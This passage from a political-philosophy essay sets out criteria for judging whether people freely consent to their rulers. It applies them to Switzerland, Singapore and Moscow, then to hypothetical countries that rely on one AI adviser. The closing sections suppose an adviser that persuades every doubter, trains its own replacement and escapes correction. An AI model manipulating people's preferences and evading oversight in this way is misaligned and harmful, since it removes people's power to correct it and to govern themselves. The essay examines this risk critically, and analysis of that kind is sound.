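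Polarisation can also cause deaths. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) compared death records with voter registrations in Florida and Ohio. After covid vaccines became available to all adults, the excess death rate was 43% higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats, after adjusting for age and state. The gap was larger in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated, which suggests that partisan attitudes to vaccines were part of the cause.

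Hostility between parties also makes rulers harder to remove. In experiments by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020), American candidates who took an undemocratic position lost only about a tenth of their votes, and strong partisans were the least willing to punish their own side. Jack Goldstone and colleagues (2010) found that partial democracies split into hostile factions were far more likely than any other type of regime to collapse into civil war or other serious instability. Vreeland's objection applies to this finding, which uses the same category of violent competition, but it would be surprising if such countries were safe.

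Narita lists polarisation, populism and barriers to trade among the likely reasons democracies' economies have grown more slowly in this century. If this is right, part of the economic case against democracy is an objection to how political parties in democracies now fight each other.

Most of these losses came from contempt for the other side, or from rules that let one party threaten everybody, and a country can reduce both without losing its opposition. Denmark also has a legal limit on government debt, but its parliament sets it so far above the actual debt that no party can use it as a threat. Danish parties still attack one another's budgets.

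## Criteria for telling free agreement from suppressed dissent, applied to cases

A high approval rate is not evidence of self-government. On 21 September 2025 Guinea's military rulers put a new constitution to a vote, and officials announced that 89% of voters had approved it. A week later Swiss voters passed a law on electronic identity with 50.4%. Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues (2026) report in *The World of Referendums* that Guinea's rulers severely restricted the media and that opposition groups boycotted the vote. That same year Hungary's government held an unofficial consultation and announced that 95% of participants opposed Ukraine's joining the European Union. Nobody could verify the result, and voters later removed the government.

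High approval can come from satisfaction, fear or one-sided information, and so can a lack of protest, so neither settles whether people agree freely.

We learn more from a government's defeats. In November 2025, Ecuador's voters rejected all four of their government's proposals, including one to allow foreign military bases. This is good evidence that Ecuadorians can refuse their rulers, even though V-Dem ranks the country only 79th in the world for liberal democracy.

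### Has self-government been lost?

A more useful question is what would happen to people who disagreed. The two best-known sources of answers are V-Dem and Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) lists hundreds of indicators, including barriers to forming a party and whether citizens can credibly threaten to force a referendum. Freedom House gives each country up to 4 points on each of 25 questions, for a maximum of 100. According to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts assess the country, advisers and regional specialists vet their conclusions, and the result is a consensus. Both organisations rely on expert judgement, and their experts may read the same news, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

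| Question | Observable sign | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can opponents speak and organise without penalty? | Few arrests for political posts; a high Freedom House score for speaking without fear | Thorough intimidation leaves few people to arrest |
| Can they reach an audience? | A high V-Dem score for the range of views in the media | People may ignore most of the media and ask a chatbot |
| Can they change the agenda? | Laws that the government dropped or rewrote after objections; V-Dem's measure of citizens' power to force a vote | Many good democracies give citizens no such power |
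| Can rulers be removed? | Rulers have lost an election and left; a high Freedom House score for the opposition's chances | A popular government may simply not have lost yet |
| Would approval survive knowledge of how it was produced? | Approval holds up after people learn who shaped their information and try rival sources | No index measures this, and a proper test takes years |

A ruler's defeat is strong evidence that people can remove their rulers, but a lack of turnover is only weak evidence that they can't. Until 2024, Botswana had no more turnover than a one-party state, but V-Dem's experts had classified it as a democracy for over 50 years, and the handover after the governing party's defeat that year supported their judgement.

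Experts also try to detect the fear that arrest figures miss. Nord and colleagues report that self-censorship in the media worsened in 39 countries between 2015 and 2025. To rate self-censorship, experts have to estimate what journalists would have written if they had felt safe, which nobody can observe.

The question about audiences is out of date. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) describes V-Dem indicators for online politics, which cover government monitoring of social media, arrests for political content and the range of views in online media, but include no separate indicator for chatbots. It also advises caution with the 2026 scores for the range of online views, because the statistical model that combines the experts' ratings had trouble reaching stable estimates.

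The final question draws on Williams's principle that people's acceptance of power does not justify it if that power produced the acceptance. V-Dem's survey on indoctrination in schools and the media measures what a government tries to teach, but not whether people would change their minds if they understood the attempt to indoctrinate them.

A high score on one question should not cancel out a low score on another. Someone who may speak freely but can reach nobody has little power to contest anything. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index partly allows for this:

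Index = ½ × (*O* × *E* × *A* × *S* × *X*) + ½ × (*O*/8 + *E*/4 + *A*/4 + *S*/8 + *X*/4)

Here *O* measures whether officials are elected, *E* how clean elections are, *A* freedom of association, *S* the share of adults who can vote, and *X* free expression and alternative sources of information. Suppose a country scores 0 on *X* and 1 on everything else. The weighted average in the second half of the formula is 0.75, but the product in the first half is 0, so the index is 0.375, below the 0.5 that V-Dem requires of a democracy.

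### Is the loss catastrophic?

A country can fail every question above without suffering a catastrophe in Ord's sense, which also depends on how far the loss extends and whether anyone can undo it.

| Question | Observable sign | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How complete is the loss? | Whether courts, local councils, unions or strikes can still stop the government; V-Dem's component scores | Institutions can survive on paper after they stop working |
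| How much of humanity does it cover? | V-Dem's population figures for each type of government | People under the same type of government can have very different amounts of power |
| Can people leave? | Emigration; a high Freedom House score for freedom of movement | Leaving helps those who go but may weaken the opposition they leave behind |
| Can it be reversed from within? | Recoveries in V-Dem's records; whether the rulers' orders still depend on people who could refuse | Nobody can observe permanence in advance |

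V-Dem classes 28% of humanity as living in closed autocracies, where people cannot choose their national leader in a multiparty election. That is a better rough figure for those who have lost nearly all power over their rulers than the more alarming counts below. HeraldNet's *It’s a free country* (2026), a column about Freedom House's latest report, says that 21% of people live in countries rated Free, down from 46% in 2005. Our World in Data, using V-Dem's classification, finds that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Much of that fall comes from India, which has 1.4 billion people and now counts as an autocracy. Yet in 2024 Indian voters took away the governing party's parliamentary majority, which Chinese voters have no way of doing.

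The right to leave can also weaken political opposition. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who can easily leave a failing organisation have less reason to stay and complain. A government that lets its critics emigrate may have fewer critics and higher approval without persuading anyone. But an open border limits the harm to each person, and refugees can continue their opposition from abroad.

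Data on reversal are easy to misread. Nord and colleagues put the success rate for autocracies that start to democratise at 70%. Only ten of the countries democratising in 2025 had begun as autocracies, and seven of those had become democracies. The 70% figure leaves out autocracies where no such change had started, so it is weak evidence of how easily people can begin one.

### Five cases

The table applies both sets of questions to three real places and two imagined ones. In the one-adviser country, a version of the contented country, opposition is legal, but everyone relies on the same AI adviser, which has persuaded nearly all of them to support the government. In the last column, the same arrangement covers the whole world and never ends.

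| Question | Switzerland | Singapore | Moscow | One-adviser country | Worldwide version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can opponents speak and organise? | Yes | Within limits | At great risk | Yes | Yes |
| Can they reach an audience? | Yes | Partly | Barely | Depends on the adviser | Depends on the adviser |
| Can they change the agenda? | Yes | Sometimes | On minor local matters | Untested | Not on anything important |
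| Can rulers be removed? | Yes, but they rarely are | Disputed | No | In law | In law only |
| Would approval survive? | Probably | Unclear | Cannot tell | Unknown | Unknown |
| How complete is the loss? | No general loss | Partial | Nearly complete | Disputed | Disputed |
| How many people does it cover? | None as a whole people | About 6 million | About 13 million | One country | Everyone |
| Can people leave? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
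| Can it be reversed from within? | Does not arise | Yes, by election | Uncertain | Yes, if people come to want it | No, by assumption |

### Switzerland

The political scientist Arend Lijphart showed how a country can combine broad agreement with strong rights of challenge. In *Patterns of Democracy* (1999), which compared 36 countries, he contrasted majoritarian democracies such as Britain, where a bare majority can take all the power, with consensus democracies, which share it as widely as possible. Switzerland was one of his main examples of consensus democracy. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2022* explains that Switzerland is typically governed by a coalition that includes four of the largest parties, and that its 26 cantons make many decisions themselves.

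Swiss parties cooperate partly because they could obstruct one another's laws. Anyone who collects 50,000 signatures within 100 days of a new federal law can force a national vote on it. A large party left out of government could take one law after another to the voters, so its rivals have a good reason to bargain with it first. Swiss agreement therefore depends on the power to disagree, whereas agreement in the policed country depends on people lacking that power.

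Critics changed the electronic identity law, for example. In 2021 voters rejected an earlier version that gave private companies an essential role. The government then proposed a system run mainly by the state, which barely passed after opponents forced another vote.

Switzerland does worst on removing rulers. Since 1848 parliament has voted out a sitting member of the seven-person government only four times, and elections hardly ever change which parties govern. Critics of consensus democracy complain that voters can't throw the whole government out. Swiss voters make up for this by rejecting the government's laws in referendums, and V-Dem ranks the country first in the world for participation.

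Lijphart also found that consensus democracies represented women and minorities better than majoritarian ones and managed their economies at least as well. With only 36 countries, the effect of the institutions is hard to separate from those of wealth and culture. Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections until 1971, and more than a quarter of its residents still can't because they are foreign nationals. Voters can also use their power against minorities. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2010* (2010) marked the country down after voters banned the building of minarets in a referendum. Freedom House's *Switzerland* (2026) gives the country 96 points out of 100, and all four missing points relate to minorities, religion or equality.

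Swissinfo's *Switzerland's referendum habit* (2026) describes a Swiss debate about these drawbacks of direct democracy as the country considered a cap on its population. The criteria can establish that most Swiss adults govern themselves, but not that they do so justly.

### Singapore, read in two ways

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959. In May 2025 it won about 66% of the vote and, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Singapore* (2026), 87 of 97 elected seats.

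On the favourable reading, Singaporeans keep choosing a government that serves them well. The ballot is secret, the count is honest, and about a third of voters chose other parties, so fear can't be stopping most people from opposing the PAP. Voters have also changed policy without removing the government. In 2011 the PAP's vote share fell to 60%, its lowest since independence, and afterwards the government built more public housing and slowed immigration. Anyone who still dislikes the system can move abroad.

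The critical reading is that the PAP keeps its support by making opposition difficult. Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) gives the country 48 out of 100, including 1 out of 4 each for media freedom, freedom of assembly and an independent judiciary, and 2 out of 4 for the opposition's realistic chance of gaining support or power. The government also uses a law against online falsehoods to order corrections or restrict access to posts. The law's targets in 2024 included an opposition party leader and a group that campaigns against the death penalty, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025). The Online Citizen's *Singapore holds 123rd place in 2026 RSF press freedom index* (2026) reports that the country ranked 123rd out of 180 for press freedom and 164th on the index's legislation component.

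The indicators do not settle the dispute, partly because they conflict. On V-Dem's liberal component, which covers courts, the rule of law and checks on the government, Singapore scores 0.77 and the United States 0.75, a difference within the margin of error. Freedom House's score for Singapore's judiciary alone would suggest a much lower figure. Singapore scores just 0.14 on V-Dem's participation measure, but that measure includes elected local government and referendums, and a city-state needs local government less than a large country does.

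A secret ballot is good evidence against preference falsification, because voters have no reason to pretend in private. It is much weaker evidence that they have had a fair chance to hear the alternatives. The best test would be to relax Singapore's restrictions on media and assembly for two or three elections and see whether support for the ruling People's Action Party (PAP) lasted. The party's defenders could reply that this might be dangerous, because Singapore had deadly ethnic riots in 1964. The riots are a serious reason for caution about speech that stirs up ethnic hatred, but a poor reason to restrict an opposition party's criticism of government policy.

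Singaporeans seem to have part of the power self-government requires. They can punish their rulers and sometimes change policy, but only on terms the rulers largely set.

### A city full of cameras

V-Dem gives Russia 0.17 for electoral democracy and 0.06 for liberal democracy. These scores cover the whole country, so they can't be used to compare Moscow with a Russian village.

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin protested on the Moscow metro by travelling with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist whom the state was prosecuting. Police found pictures of the protest online and arrested him in the metro a few days later, apparently using facial recognition cameras to find him. A Russian court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but by then Russia had left the European human rights system.

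Police in Cardiff, Wales, have also used facial recognition on crowds. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued them, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that their use of it had been unlawful. His lawsuit held the police accountable for how they used the technology, though they changed their rules and later started using it again.

The technology was similar in both cities, so the number of cameras is a poor measure of lost self-government. If Moscow removed all its cameras, its people would still have no realistic way to vote out the president. But AI may worsen or prolong the loss by stopping opposition from growing, as facial recognition seems to have done in parts of China.

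### One adviser for everybody

Nobody in the one-adviser country would be arrested for founding an opposition party. But most citizens who heard about the party would ask the adviser whether the party's ideas made sense, and most would accept the answer. The adviser would therefore have more influence over the party's chances than any newspaper or television channel has today.

Much depends on who can change the adviser. If citizens can inspect its instructions, vote to alter them and switch to a competitor whenever they like, it resembles a newspaper that everyone happens to trust, and the people may still govern themselves. If one ministry or company controls the adviser and nobody can overrule that controller, the controller dominates the people in Pettit's sense, even if the advice is always honest. The country then also fails Dahl's test of independent sources of information.

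To test how far approval of the government depends on the AI adviser, researchers could choose 2,000 citizens at random, leave half of them with the adviser, and give the other half several rival advisers with different political leanings for a year. Suppose 92% of both groups supported the government at first. If support in the second group fell only to 88%, most of the approval would seem not to depend on the original adviser. If it fell to 60%, about a third of the approval had depended on it.

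This test has problems. The rivals might be persuasive rather than right, so people should have several that disagree with one another. People might also keep their opinions out of habit. But in the experiments with human debaters, most of AI's effect on opinions faded within months. If that is also true of an adviser people have used for years, a year without it should reveal a good deal.

If a government refused to allow the test, its people could not find out whether it had manipulated anyone. That alone is a reason to doubt that their approval counts as informed consent, though the refusal would not prove manipulation.

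### The same country everywhere, for good

If every country shared one AI adviser, dissatisfied people would have nowhere else to go and no freer society to compare with their own. Researchers could still run the test with rival advisers if somebody built them, but the builders would probably ask the shared adviser for help.

Permanence is harder to combine with free opposition. If people could still found a party, win an election and replace the adviser, the arrangement could end, and calling it permanent would only be a prediction that nobody will ever want to end it. That prediction could be correct for a harmless reason, just as people may never again want to bring back slavery and nobody thinks this makes them less free.

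But suppose the arrangement lasts because the adviser persuades every doubter, in every generation, and also trains its own replacement. People would keep the legal right to change course, but the adviser would ensure that too few ever wanted to. Their votes would be no real check on the adviser, because it would shape the preferences behind them. If nobody could correct the adviser either, the people would have lost effective power over their future, even if their elections looked free.

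V-Dem and Freedom House could easily miss this loss of self-government, because opponents and the press would be free and every election would be clean. To detect it, somebody would need access to the adviser's training and the authority to change that training.

### Shared verdicts and disputed ones

People who disagree about the value of dissent can still agree on many of these cases. Holders of all four positions can accept that most Swiss adults govern themselves and that the people of Moscow do not. Hobbes might think that Moscow's order was worth what its people lost, but he could still admit that they could not replace their ruler. Holders of all four positions can also accept that none of the cases confined to one city or country is an existential catastrophe, since the rest of humanity would still have its future.

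The dispute over Singapore is mostly factual. If the PAP would win just as easily with a free press and unrestricted assembly, its critics should give more credence to its claim to consent, though they could still object to the restrictions. If it would lose, its defenders could no longer cite its victories as proof of free agreement. They could still argue, as Bell does, that good government matters more than competitive elections, but then the dispute would be about values.

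More facts would also help with the one-adviser country, particularly about who controls the adviser and how people's opinions change without it. But even if the adviser were honest, its controller never interfered, and life was good, Pettit would still object to the controller's unchecked power. Someone who cares only about welfare might see nothing wrong.

The worldwide version depends on the same disagreement, with far more at stake. Those who think self-government is valuable in itself have a strong argument for calling its permanent loss an existential catastrophe. A defender of low-conflict societies might see a lasting peace, and someone with a narrow definition of catastrophe might point out that nobody had died. Neither could reply that people will eventually regain self-government, because the case assumes that they won't. Anyone who denies that it is a catastrophe therefore has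 to argue that people lose little of value when they lose the power to change course, or that the adviser is so reliably right that they will never need that power.
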